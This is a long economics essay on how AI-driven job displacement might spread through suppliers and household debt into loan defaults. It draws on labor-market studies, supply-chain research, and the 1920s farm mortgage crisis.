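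Moder and Pommer then compared occupations within the same narrow industry, year by year. Between 2019 and 2025, high-risk jobs grew by around 15 percentage points less than low-risk ones, and the gap has widened faster since late 2022. They found no significant difference in wage growth.

The design deals with over-hiring fairly well, because firms that only shed their pandemic recruits would return to the 2019 level, not fall below it. Comparing jobs within an industry also removes any effect of interest rates that falls equally on all its jobs, but not the effect of employers cutting designers before electricians when credit tightens. The estimates don't show whether high-risk jobs were already falling behind before 2019, as many clerical jobs had been for decades. The risk measure is based on which jobs AI could replace, not on which employers had adopted it.

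### Studies that find little or no effect

Unemployment among recent college graduates was no higher in the summer of 2026 than in earlier summers, according to Fairlie and Wu (2026), *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through June, July and August. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, which makes summer a good time to look for signs that AI is shutting graduates out of work. The group's unemployment also hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

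Older graduates and young non-graduates face the same interest rates, so these comparisons remove much of the effect of the general slowdown. But unemployment figures miss some lost demand, because the household survey counts a graduate who hoped to be an analyst but works in a café as employed. The payroll study and this one can both be right if young people are finding other work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

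The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a similar comparison and casts doubt on AI as the cause, because unemployment rose over three years for young people with and without degrees. This is evidence against AI as the main cause, but AI could still be making things worse for graduates. New graduates' unemployment reached 5.6 percent early in the year, according to a policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR. The brief also reports that personnel managers say AI leads them to avoid hiring more than to dismiss workers.

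Evidence from Europe looks much like that from the United States. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study, that French employers had cut permanent hires of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, while total employment at heavy users of AI was not clearly different from that at other firms. The German ifo Institute, in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), also reports fewer young people starting exposed jobs and stable employment overall. These findings count against explanations specific to the United States, but they don't rule out higher interest rates as a cause, because rates rose in Europe in 2022 too.

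Employers may also cut pay rather than jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found slower real wage growth since 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, but no detectable job losses. This conflicts with the ECB result on wages, and the payroll study also found little difference in base pay, so the evidence that AI is holding down pay is thin.

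Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, and that unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which lost about a million people in a year. Employers blamed AI for 28 percent of the 75,321 job cuts they announced that month, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That is about 21,000 jobs, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Employers may also blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. But the blame has spread beyond technology firms. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

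### Why capability runs ahead of adoption

These employment figures mostly describe the effect of older and weaker AI. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

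An employer can't turn a score like that directly into savings, because someone has to check which results are good. Suppose a project takes a person 20 hours and checking the AI's attempt takes 3. On 100 projects, checking takes 300 hours, and people must redo every failure. At a success rate of 2.5 percent the total is 2,250 hours, more than the 2,000 needed to do everything by hand. At 41.3 percent it is about 1,470 hours, a saving of about a quarter. In this example, improvements in AI reduce the hours of human work needed only once the success rate passes 15 percent. So a long period with little effect on jobs is weak evidence that there will be little effect later.

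Firms also take time to adopt a new technology and reorganize around it. In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr reported that 17 percent of American businesses used AI in December 2025, as did about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. In a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, 88 percent used AI, but most were still experimenting with it. Barr compared this with electricity, which took decades to raise factory output substantially because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. Firms that adopt a new technology often lose money on it at first, and some give up.

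Barr described three ways in which this could go:

- Gradual adoption. AI spreads somewhat faster than earlier technologies and productivity grows strongly. Some occupations shrink, but slowly enough for most workers to retrain or find other jobs, and real wages rise.
- Rapid adoption, or a "jobless boom". AI agents take over many professional and service jobs, and vehicles and robots take over much of transport and manufacturing. Layoffs soar, and many people eventually leave the labor force. Output is far higher, but demand for labor is much lower.
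- A stall. AI stops improving, perhaps for want of data, electricity or capital, or the investment boom ends abruptly. Workers are safer, but the risk moves to the lenders and investors who paid for the data centers, as it did after the overbuilding of railroads in the late 19th century.

Barr judged that the research best fitted gradual adoption, and the evidence since February still mostly fits it. AI has clearly kept improving, but a stall could still come if firms fail to make use of it or investors lose patience. Barr expected the disruption to workers to be painful but fairly short.

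### Speed, loans and retraining

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from over 25 million in 1920 to about 4 million in the mid-1950s. The table compares the yearly pace of that decline with the job figures above.

| What declined | Period | Average change per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farm horses and mules | 1920–1929 | −2.9% |
| Farm horses and mules | 1920 to mid-1950s | −5% |
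| US jobs at high risk of substitution, all ages (Moder and Pommer) | 2019–2025 | −0.7% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the more exposed jobs (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Nov 2022–June 2026 | −3.2% |

The number of young workers in AI-exposed jobs has been falling about as fast as the number of horses did in the 1920s, while high-risk jobs as a whole have declined much more slowly. Hiring can fall for years before total employment drops much, just as the number of colts fell before the horse population did.

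How fast demand falls matters more to lenders than how far it falls. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and 3 percent of them retire each year. If demand fell by half over 40 years, employers would need 1,250 fewer people each year. More than that would retire every year, so nobody would have to lose a job. If demand fell by only 30 percent but did so in three years, employers would need 10,000 fewer people each year. Retirements would cover only 2,400 to 3,000 of them, and about 22,000 workers would lose their jobs over the three years.

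Most of those 22,000 would have taken on their debts while their pay looked safe. A worker who has six months of savings and needs two years to qualify for a job at similar pay faces a year and a half of payments with no obvious way to make them. When a decline takes decades, people see it coming. Students choose other careers, and a bank can check an applicant's current pay before making a new five-year loan, though it can't reconsider a loan it has already made. Farm horses took longer to disappear than a 30-year mortgage takes to repay, but farm incomes had collapsed by 1921, well before the loans made during the boom were due to be repaid.

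Employers can still cut jobs gradually as they adopt AI. Blumenfeld reports that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. That is 5 to 9 percent a year over about four years, and ordinary departures could cover much of it. But other employers in the same towns may be making the same cuts, which would leave departing workers with fewer places to go.

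## How a fall in demand reaches suppliers

An employer that cuts 100 office jobs also needs 100 fewer desks and software accounts, and the people who held those jobs stop buying lunch nearby. The second premise of the argument is that suppliers like these lose enough income to get into financial trouble. Growers of oats and hay probably did when motor vehicles replaced horses. Whether businesses that serve offices and their workers would too depends on how much of their income comes from the jobs AI takes over and on what else they can sell.

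### Why the loss travels to suppliers

A demand shock is a change in what buyers want, and a supply shock is a change in how cheaply an industry can produce. If tire makers find a cheaper way to make tires, carmakers gain because they buy the tires. VoxEU's *Networks and macroeconomic shocks* uses this example to show that supply shocks mostly reach an industry's customers. But if people want fewer cars, carmakers order fewer tires and the tire makers lose sales, though the price of a car may hardly change.

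Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2015), in *Networks and the Macroeconomy*, tested this on 392 American industries, using government input-output tables. One of their demand shocks was competition from Chinese imports between 1991 and 2009. Imports can also rise because an American industry is already doing badly, so they isolated the part of the increase that matched China's export growth to eight other rich countries.

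A fairly large rise in imports (one standard deviation) cut the affected industry's growth in value added by 3.4 percentage points. Value added is roughly an industry's sales minus what it pays other firms. When a rise of that size hit an industry's customers instead, the industry's own growth fell by 7.6 points. The rise had no significant effect on industries that bought from the affected ones. Changes in federal spending produced much the same pattern.

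Acemoglu and his colleagues also calculated that the total loss after ten years was 6.4 times the direct loss. This figure is better evidence of which industries lose than of how much the whole economy loses, because their method compares industries with each other in the same year. It therefore leaves out anything that helps all industries equally, including extra spending by consumers who saved money on Chinese goods.

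Stocks of unsold goods can make the effect on suppliers larger still. Suppose a shop sells 100 bags of feed a month and keeps a month's sales in stock. If sales fall to 90, the shop also needs only 90 in stock, so it orders 80 that month. A 10 percent fall in sales has become a 20 percent fall in orders. Ferrari (2022), in *Inventories, Demand Shocks Propagation and Amplification in Supply Chains*, found that industries far from the final buyer responded up to three times as strongly as the makers of final goods. This matters less for the displacement of office workers than it did for that of horses, because businesses don't hold stocks of lunches or office space as they do of feed.

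A fall in demand does not always reach suppliers. *The Formation of Production Networks* (2025) cites work by Kisat and Phan, who found that India's sudden withdrawal of most of its banknotes in 2016 hurt the customers of affected firms but had no meaningful effect on their suppliers. That may be because the cash shortage also made it hard for firms to operate, which would make it partly a supply shock.

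AI is also partly a supply shock, because it lowers production costs for the firm that adopts it and may lower prices for that firm's customers. The model that Acemoglu and his colleagues used has much the same limit as Leontief's table, because every industry spends a fixed share of its revenue on each input. Their results are therefore of little use for studying how AI replaces workers, and more useful for studying what follows once a firm has lost sales.

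### An example with three firms

Suppose an insurer pays a call center $1,000,000 a year to answer its customers. Out of every dollar, the call center spends 60 cents on wages, pays 30 cents to a technology company that runs its phones and software, and keeps 10 cents. The technology company spends 40 cents of each dollar it receives on wages and pays 40 cents to a data center.

The insurer now buys an AI system for $100,000 that handles 40 percent of the calls. If each firm cuts its spending in proportion to its lost sales, the losses are:

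| Who loses | Loss per year |
| --- | --- |
| Call center (sales) | $400,000 |
| Technology company (sales) | $120,000 |
| Data center (sales) | $48,000 |
| Employees of the call center and the technology company (wages, already part of their employers' lost sales) | $288,000 |

Much of the money ends up elsewhere in the economy, since the insurer saves $300,000 and the AI company gains $100,000 in sales. But labor is the main cost of office work, so the employees lose more than the two suppliers combined, and the largest part of the damage passes through households.

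A company that loses sales does not always cut its spending on suppliers in proportion. A call center with five years left on its lease, for example, goes on paying the full rent. Its landlord loses nothing at first, and the call center's owners and lenders bear the loss until the lease runs out or the company fails. The pandemic model in *In and out of lockdown* (2021) uses the common assumption that companies cut their spending on suppliers in proportion to lost sales.

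### Unpaid bills

When a customer fails, its suppliers may lose money they have already earned. Most firms sell on trade credit, delivering goods before the buyer pays. In a sample of American firms, unpaid bills to suppliers came to about 15 percent of total assets, compared with 7 percent for short-term bank loans.

*Credit Chains* (Kiyotaki and Moore, 1997) shows how one firm's shortage of cash can spread to others. Firm A has ordered 100 custom-made parts from firm B at $1 each, and B needs that $100 to pay firm C for parts it has ordered. A turns out to have only $60, so it takes 60 parts. B sells the other 40 for 50 cents each because they are less useful to other buyers. B now has $80, so it takes only 80 parts from C. C sells the other 20 for 50 cents each and ends up with $90. The shortage shrinks from $40 at A to $20 at B and $10 at C.

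Usually, though, B would give A more time. Selling the 40 parts today brings in only $20, so unless B can double that money, it does better to wait for the full $40. A also prefers this. But B now has only $60 to pay C, which faces the same choice. The extra time makes things worse for the firms after B, because the whole $40 shortage moves down the chain until it reaches a firm with enough cash to absorb it.

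Kiyotaki and Moore also point out that total activity falls when some firms run short of cash, even if others have more than they need. AI could well produce that combination, with the firms that adopt it saving large sums while their contractors lose business.

*Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure* (Jacobson and von Schedvin, 2012) combined the accounts of all Swedish companies from 1992 to 2010 with records of the money that bankrupt customers owed them. About 9 percent of companies had a customer go bankrupt in a given year, and suppliers usually got almost nothing back. From 2004 to 2010, suppliers' losses from these bankruptcies were about twice what Swedish banks lost on loans to non-financial firms.

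In an average year, 2 percent of companies went bankrupt. A customer's failure raised a supplier's risk by about 2 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The risk grew with the size of the unpaid bill, which averaged 2.2 percent of the supplier's assets among all suppliers that lost a customer this way and 9.7 percent among those that then went bankrupt. Suppliers with plenty of cash and little debt coped better.

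A bad year for one industry could make its customers and suppliers fail together, even if neither caused the other's failure. Jacobson and von Schedvin compared firms in the same industry, place and year, and still found that a customer's failure made its suppliers more likely to fail. In 2012 they attributed this mainly to unpaid bills, but the version they published in 2015 also gives weight to lost sales.

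These figures also suggest that chains of failure are usually short. If 9 percent of companies face an extra risk of 2 points, that adds a little under 0.2 points to a bankruptcy rate of 2 percent, or about one bankruptcy in eleven. A hundred failures would lead to roughly nine more, and those nine to about one more. Chains can matter much more in a crisis. During the Swedish banking crisis of the early 1990s, a third of the companies that went bankrupt had had a customer fail, compared with 19 percent over the whole period.

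Trade credit can spread trouble to customers as well as suppliers. Amberg, Jacobson and colleagues (2016), in *Curbing Shocks to Corporate Liquidity*, studied Swedish firms that lost money when the company transporting their cash collapsed after a fraud. These firms took more credit from their suppliers and gave less to their customers. *Credit Chains and Sectoral Comovement* found that, across 43 countries, two manufacturing industries rise and fall together more closely when they use more trade credit. Bocola and Bornstein, in *The Macroeconomics of Trade Credit*, show that trade credit can either amplify or soften a shock, partly because suppliers can turn customers' promises to pay into cash at a bank.

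A firm that cuts its costs by replacing workers with AI, such as an insurer, can pay its bills more easily than before. Unpaid bills would come instead from firms whose whole business is selling the displaced work, such as call centers, staffing agencies and small design studios. Many other suppliers give little credit. Landlords usually collect rent in advance, software companies often bill a year ahead, and cafés take payment at the counter. These suppliers stand to lose future sales, which hurts more slowly than an unpaid bill and leaves them time to adjust.

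### Software sold per user

Software vendors can lose revenue when their customers cut staff, because they typically charge for each employee with an account, known as a seat. A company that pays $150 a month per seat for 100 support staff spends $180,000 a year. If it keeps only 60 of them, it spends $108,000. The consultancy Bain's *Per-Seat Software Pricing Isn't Dead, but New Models Are Gaining Steam* gives automated customer service as the case in which charging per human stops making sense.

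The large software vendors are still growing. According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, paid Microsoft 365 seats at businesses grew by 5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue from the business version grew by 17 percent. Much of the revenue growth must therefore have come from higher prices and added products, including AI tools. The new seats were mostly at small firms and among frontline workers, who are less exposed to AI than the office staff of large companies. This is consistent with AI holding down seat numbers at large companies, but most of their staff may already have had seats.

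*Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that revenue at Salesforce, which sells sales software, grew 13 percent, but the company expects growth of only 8 to 10 percent next quarter. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called its seats "durable". Salesforce had persuaded customers to sign longer contracts, which would delay any fall in revenue.

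Workday sells personnel and finance software, and its fees depend largely on how many people a customer employs. Riley (2026), in *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*, reports subscription growth of 12.8 percent and a forecast of 10 percent. Revenue contracted for the next 12 months grew by 12.3 percent, but all contracted revenue grew by only 6.1 percent, so the part due later grew by about 3 percent. Customers may be reluctant to commit to today's headcount for years ahead, although the timing of a few big renewals could also explain the slower growth.

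Other managers say their seats are growing. Octopus Intelligence's *Saas Platform Seats Are Not Dying. The Margin Is* quotes ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, as saying that its active seats are rising and that half of its new business no longer depends on them. Executives have an incentive to tell investors this, but they would struggle to hide falling seat numbers for long. Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* attributes the industry's slowdown to existing customers increasing their spending by less than they used to. That slowdown lasted several years, so AI can't be the whole cause.

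Software is also easier to reuse than most things. An AI agent that answers customers needs the same records and permissions as the person it replaced, and the vendor can charge for the agent's work instead of the person's seat. Many buyers would welcome that. Futurum's *The Pricing Split* (2026) describes a survey in which, among buyers who cared most about pricing, 12.6 percent preferred to pay by the seat for ordinary business software, the least popular of five options, while 28.9 percent preferred to pay by use. For AI products, though, buyers were asking for seats. A vendor that makes the switch could keep most of its revenue, unless customers use AI to build their own replacement. This matters to lenders because many software companies have borrowed against their subscriptions.

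### Office space

Offices are much harder to reuse than software or farmland. Turning an office block into apartments takes years, and many blocks are too deep for every apartment to have windows. Long leases give landlords some protection. With ten-year leases, a tenth of which expire each year, landlords would lose only 3 percent of their rented space a year even if every tenant renewed for 30 percent less space.

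American offices emptied after 2020 mainly because people worked from home, and in 2026 they were filling up again, which does not look like the effect of mass displacement. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why empty offices affect more than landlords*, reports that 18.3 percent of office space was vacant in the second quarter, after the largest quarterly fall in vacancy since 2015. In top-quality buildings the figure was 12.3 percent. Davis (2026), in *Stabilizing Footprints, Demand Shifts Drive U.S. Office Leasing in Q3*, reports that tenants have largely stopped reducing their space and that few new buildings are competing for them.

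AI firms have accounted for 30 percent of office leasing in San Francisco since 2023, and the city's vacancy rate fell from 34.7 to 29.7 percent in a year (The Real Deal, *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand*, 2026). Office demand in most other large markets was still below its 2018 and 2019 level (Neely, *San Francisco is only US gateway market to eclipse pre-pandemic office demand*, 2026). In New York, AI firms took a fairly modest share of the space (Getlen, *How Bad Would an AI Bust Be for New York’s Office Market?*, 2026).

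AI companies are leasing offices in the wrong places to offset displacement elsewhere. If insurers in Hartford, Connecticut, replaced half their clerks with AI, an AI company's new lease in San Francisco would not help a Hartford landlord. Nearly a fifth of US offices are also already vacant, and older buildings would probably take most of the loss from a fall in demand.

### Commuting, lunch, housing and training

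A café near an office can move or serve other customers, and its staff can find other work fairly quickly, but a commuter railway can't move and costs almost as much to run half-empty as full. Both kinds of business suffered when remote work emptied offices, and Nordqvist notes that buildings without tenants still strain nearby businesses and city budgets. But the American payroll study found that total employment in the most exposed occupations had still grown, so AI has probably not taken many customers from these businesses yet.

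Houses last for decades and can't be moved, so when a city loses its main employer and people slowly leave, prices have to fall far enough for someone to want the homes, as happened in Detroit. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that shocks also spread between industries located in the same areas, even after allowing for what they buy from each other. This local effect was at least as large as the one through supply chains, though they were less sure of it. Their evidence came from manufacturing, which often dominates a town. Most office work is in big cities with many kinds of employer, so the damage to housing would be milder, except where one exposed industry dominates.

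A coding school can lose its students long before programmers lose their jobs, because it depends on people entering the occupation rather than those already in it. The fall in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations is a bad sign for such schools. A university can move money from programming to nursing, though it will need different teachers, but a school that teaches only programming has no other courses to move money to. Graduates who borrowed to pay for their training are in a worse position, because the skill may lose its value while they still owe the loan.

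### Where the comparison with horses fails

Displacing workers does more economic damage than displacing horses did, because workers also lose an income. Suppose an employer spends $60,000 a year on a worker's wages and $12,000 on the worker's software, desk and equipment. If the employer cuts the job, the firms that supply those items lose $12,000 a year, and the household loses up to $60,000. The shops, landlords and lenders that depend on the household therefore have more at stake than the suppliers of software and equipment.

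A displaced worker, however, still needs food and a home, so suppliers lose a far smaller share of demand per worker than feed growers lost for each horse that disappeared. Suppose a worker on $60,000 is out of work for six months, receives $500 a week in unemployment benefits, and then finds a job that pays 15 percent less. Income falls 36 percent in the first year, to $38,500, and then stays 15 percent below its old level. Savings or a partner's pay would further reduce the effect on spending.

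But American states cap unemployment benefits, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI pay well. A worker on $150,000 with the same $500 cap and six months of unemployment would lose 49 percent in the first year. Congress could raise the benefits, as it did during the pandemic, but mortgage payments would still be due while it decided.

Displaced workers can also change occupation, much as farmers in the 1920s planted other crops on land that had grown horse feed. This helps the workers but can spread the damage to others. If many former designers and clerks apply for jobs in sales or teaching, they make it harder for people already in those occupations to get a raise. The European Central Bank's wage comparison shows no sign of this so far.

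Finally, displaced workers have debts, which horses did not. The debts in the 1920s belonged to farmers and were mostly secured on land, which still grew crops after the horses had gone. Displaced workers owe money on houses, cars and credit cards, and they planned to repay it out of wages. A lender can take a farm or a house, but it can't take a worker's earning power, which AI would have made less valuable.

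## How lost income turns into loan default

The argument's third premise is that many suppliers and workers default because their incomes fall while their loan payments stay the same. American farmers went through this after 1920, and figures from Minnesota allow a realistic example.

### One farm's accounts

Just over half of the Minnesota farms counted in the 1920 census had a mortgage. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Agricultural Depression, 1920–1934*, the mortgaged farms owed more than $254 million, or about $3,650 each, and interest on farm loans was 5 to 7 percent a year. Land averaged $109 an acre, more than twice its 1910 price.

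Suppose a farmer bought 110 acres near the top of the boom for $12,000 and borrowed half the money at 6 percent. He owes more than the average mortgaged farmer because he bought late. The other figures in the table are invented. The second column shows the year after the price of everything he sells has halved.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales of crops and livestock | $2,800 | $1,400 |
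| Seed, repairs, hired help | $1,000 | $800 |
| Property tax | $110 | $110 |
| Mortgage interest | $360 | $360 |
| Left for the family | $1,330 | $130 |

When sales fall by half, the family loses 90 percent of the money it lives on. Without the mortgage, that money would still fall from $1,690 to $490, a loss of 71 percent. Most of the loss therefore occurs because costs and taxes barely change, and interest then takes most of the remaining $490. Minnesota farmers' cash income fell by nearly half, from $438 million in 1918 to $229 million in 1922, so the assumed drop in sales is realistic.

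The debt also took much more corn to repay. At the 1919 price of $1.30 a bushel, about 4,600 bushels would have paid off the $6,000. A year later corn sold for 47 cents, and the same debt took almost 12,800 bushels. Alston (1984), in *Farm foreclosure moratorium legislation*, blamed the high foreclosure rates of the 1920s and 1930s largely on this combination of fixed dollar payments and falling earnings.

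### When everyone repays at once

When many borrowers try to get out of debt at the same time, they can push each other deeper into it. Irving Fisher's *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) starts with an economy that has too much debt, in which debtors or creditors become alarmed. Borrowers rush to sell goods and property for cash. When they repay their banks, the deposits they pay with disappear, which leaves less money in the economy. People also spend the remaining money more slowly, so prices fall. Businesses still owe the same number of dollars, but their inventory and property are worth less, so some go bankrupt and others cut output and jobs.

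Suppose borrowers owe $100 million and sell enough to repay $10 million of it. If the selling lowers prices by 20 percent, the remaining $90 million buys as many goods as $112.5 million did before. Repayment reduces the real burden on borrowers as a group only if prices fall by a smaller percentage than the debt does.

Fisher assumed that nobody intervened to stop the fall in prices, which a central bank can try to do. His account fits 1929 to 1933 better than the 1920s, because crop prices recovered part of their loss after 1921. It fits AI displacement even less well. If AI lowers the cost of answering phone calls, prices in general should not collapse unless job losses are so widespread that spending falls everywhere. A displaced worker's debt grows relative to their pay, but other people's debts stay as manageable as before. Fisher's process could still occur in a single city if many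 laid-off owners sold their homes at once and lowered the value of their neighbors' homes.

### Farm mortgages and foreclosures

Farmers entered the price collapse with a great deal of new debt. *Commodity Price Shocks and Financial Stability* (Messer and Rieder, 2024) cites earlier research finding that farm mortgage debt rose by an average of 83 percent across the states in the 1910s. The terms of these loans were also dangerous, according to the paper. Mortgages that banks made between 1917 and 1921 ran for an average of 1.4 years in the South and 5 years in New England, and the farmer typically owed a large final sum, called a balloon payment, at the end.

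A farmer with a loan like this expects to replace it with a new one, and the size of the new loan depends on what the land is worth by then. If the bank lends up to half the value of a farm, and the $12,000 farm has dropped to $8,000 when the $6,000 loan comes due, the bank offers $4,000. The farmer has to find the other $2,000 in a year when the farm leaves his family $130. He could sell the land, repay the bank and keep $2,000, but buyers had become scarce. By 1921, voluntary farm sales had dropped below their 1915 level. So he can lose a farm that is worth more than he owes. An American homeowner with a 30-year mortgage doesn't face this risk, because the monthly payments gradually repay the whole loan.

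As a result, U.S. farmers lost an average of 17.5 farms per thousand each year between 1921 and 1940, or about 96,000 farms a year. The rate had never passed 3.2 per thousand in any earlier year. These figures come from *Farm Foreclosures in the United States During the Interwar Period* (Alston, 1983), which also counts bankruptcies and farms that owners sold or signed over to avoid foreclosure, so the rate roughly measures all involuntary transfers. Over twenty years it adds up to about 35 transfers for every 100 farms, although some farms must have been transferred more than once.

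The Great Depression doesn't fully explain the average level of distress through 1940. In the county records that Messer and Rieder assembled, distress was already high through the 1920s and only modestly higher after 1929.

Alston compared states and found results consistent with three causes of farm foreclosures: depressed farm earnings, optimistic expansion during the war, and differences in how much mortgage debt farmers carried. More urban states had fewer foreclosures, perhaps because farmers there could find other work or had steadier customers. His state-level data begin in 1926, so they miss the first years after the crash. Messer and Rieder, whose records go back further, also find that falling crop prices predict involuntary transfers, but only partly explain the differences between regions.

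### Why foreclosures came two years late

Farm prices began to fall in 1920, but involuntary transfers didn't start to rise until 1922. Part of the delay came from the length of the loans, since a farmer who borrowed for three years in 1919 didn't owe the balloon payment until 1922. Some lenders also chose to wait. After a default, the law in most states gave the farmer another 12 to 24 months to pay what he owed and reclaim the land.

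Families used the time to squeeze money out of everything else. Jones and Durand (1954), in *Location of Areas of Farm Mortgage Distress*, point out that a farm can be in serious trouble while its owner makes every payment. The family lives more poorly, leaves the barn unrepaired, and wears out the soil to get one more crop. A lender who looked only at missed payments in 1921 would have thought the loans much safer than they were.

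Alston notes that lenders who delayed foreclosing on farms averted few foreclosures, because farm earnings did not improve substantially until the Second World War. Delay works when the borrower's income will recover, as when a bank lets a laid-off accountant skip six payments and the accountant finds similar work within a few months. If the occupation has shrunk for good, the bank has only postponed the default, and the unpaid interest has made the debt larger.

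### Unable to pay, or unwilling

Mortgage defaults have two basic explanations. In a cash-flow default, a setback such as a job loss or an illness leaves the borrower unable to make the payments. In a strategic default, the borrower could pay but owes more than the property is worth (is "underwater") and decides to let the lender have it. Someone who owes $300,000 on a house worth $200,000 can escape $100,000 of debt that way. But defaulting also damages the owner's credit record, brings the cost of moving, and in some places allows the lender to go after the owner's other property.

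For some years economists have leaned toward a third view, the double trigger, in which default usually takes both a loss of income and a house worth less than the loan. An owner who loses a job but has a house worth more than the loan can sell it and repay the lender. An owner who owes more than the house is worth but is still employed tends to keep paying, because the family needs somewhere to live and prices may recover. An owner with both problems struggles to make the payments and can't repay the full loan by selling.

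Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages*, tested the three explanations on American homeowners who defaulted while underwater, meaning they owed more than their homes were worth. Earlier researchers' data missed many of the misfortunes in borrowers' lives, so a default with no visible cause looked like a choice. Ganong and Noel estimated how much misfortune the data were missing by using a comparison group of borrowers who had no motive to walk away. They found that negative equity alone caused only 6 percent of the underwater defaults. Earlier estimates had put strategic default at 30 to 70 percent of foreclosures in the Great Recession, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

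Most of the remaining defaults don't fit the double-trigger theory. Ganong and Noel attribute 70 percent of defaults to misfortune alone and 24 percent to misfortune and negative equity acting together. On these figures, most of the underwater defaulters would have defaulted even if their houses had been worth more than their loans. Selling a house takes months, and an owner who expects to find work soon may not try until it is too late. This could explain why the option to sell prevents fewer defaults than the theory implies.

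If this is right, AI displacement could cause mortgage defaults while house prices are still high. House prices would then mostly determine how much the lender loses on each default, as land prices did for the imaginary bank's farm loans.

Messer and Rieder give choice a larger role in explaining the farm defaults of the 1920s. In their model, a farmer can pay the mortgage and plant another crop, or stop paying, lose the farm and live on savings. Suppose he has $800. Interest takes $360 and planting takes $400, which leaves $40. Next year's crop will bring $1,600 if prices recover and $700 if they don't, and he will owe another $360 in interest. Staying therefore leaves him with $1,280 or $380, compared with the $800 he keeps if he gives up the farm now. If he thinks the chance of recovery is 50 percent, he expects $830 from staying and narrowly prefers to stay. If he puts the chance at 30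 percent, he expects $650 and gives up the farm, unless keeping the home and land is worth at least the $150 difference to him. A farmer with only $500 doesn't have this choice, because he can't pay for both the interest and the planting.

Messer and Rieder used futures prices, the prices at which traders agree to buy and sell a crop at a later date, to measure what farmers expected. More farms went through involuntary transfers in counties whose crops had lower futures prices. The public version of their work, *Income Shocks and the Mechanics of Bank Distress*, reports more generally that both actual and expected falls in income led to defaults.

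That is reasonable evidence that expectations mattered, but weaker evidence that it was farmers who acted on them. Bankers could read futures prices too, and a banker who expected cheap corn had good reason to refuse to refinance a loan when it came due. A farmer who couldn't refinance would lose the farm even if he was hopeful about prices. It is also hard to tell whether farmers chose to default or were forced to, because an owner with little money left is both less able to pay and more tempted to stop.

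Falling land prices eventually gave some farmers a strategic motive to default as well. By the late 1930s Minnesota land averaged $35 an acre, so the 110 acres that cost $12,000 would have sold for about $3,850, well below the $6,000 loan. The federal land banks, which Congress had set up to lend to farmers, limited their loans to about half of a farm's value. Even so, Jones and Durand's tables show that they lost 7.1 percent of what they lent between 1917 and 1933, with losses ranging from none in Rhode Island to 26 percent in Wisconsin. The limit protected the banks on good Corn Belt land in Illinois, where they lost 2 percent, but failed badly on the northern plains in North Dakota, where they lost 25 percent.

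### What losing a job does to mortgage payments

In a long-running U.S. household survey, the mortgage default rate from 2009 to 2017 was 8.5 percent for unemployed borrowers and 2.4 percent for employed ones. These figures come from *Individual and Local Effects of Unemployment on Mortgage Defaults* (Rendon and Bazer, 2021), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Borrowers counted as in default if they were at least 60 days behind on their main mortgage.

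Job loss explains only part of that gap. Low-income and less educated borrowers, for example, default more often anyway and are also more likely to be out of work. The gap fell from 6.2 percentage points to 4 when Rendon and Bazer allowed for such differences, and to 3 when they also allowed for hidden factors that might cause both unemployment and default. Gerardi and colleagues, whose earlier work they cite, estimated a larger effect of 5 to 13 points. Rendon and Bazer's sample is small for this purpose. Only roughly 600 of its 12,300 or so observations are of unemployed people, so the 8.5 percent represents about 50 defaults.

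Having savings mattered about as much as having a job. Borrowers with less than $1,000 in cash or similar assets, around a quarter of the sample, had a default rate 7 percentage points higher than the others. Unemployment also had a far larger effect in a bad year on borrowers with large loans. In the 2009 survey, it raised the default rate by an estimated 14 points or so among those who owed a lot relative to the value of their homes, although very few people surveyed can have been both out of work and that heavily in debt.

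Most unemployed borrowers keep paying. In the same survey, even among unemployed households with less than one month's mortgage payment in savings, more than 80 percent were up to date with their mortgages. They presumably rely on a partner's pay or help from relatives, or fall behind on other payments.

Rendon and Bazer also found that when a state's unemployment rate rises, defaults increase by more than the job losses alone seem to explain. If another 1 percent of borrowers lost their jobs and nothing else changed, the default rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points. But a 1-point rise in state unemployment was associated with an increase of 0.16 points. People who keep their jobs in a bad local economy may lose overtime or find that banks have become stricter about lending.

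If AI displacement raised a state's unemployment rate by 10 points, these estimates imply that the default rate would rise from its average of 2.7 percent by roughly 0.4 points on the individual estimate or 1.6 points on the state estimate. The smaller rise would be a minor problem for lenders, but the larger one would be serious. Neither estimate comes from job losses on that scale or from workers whose occupation was disappearing, so the true effect could be larger than both.

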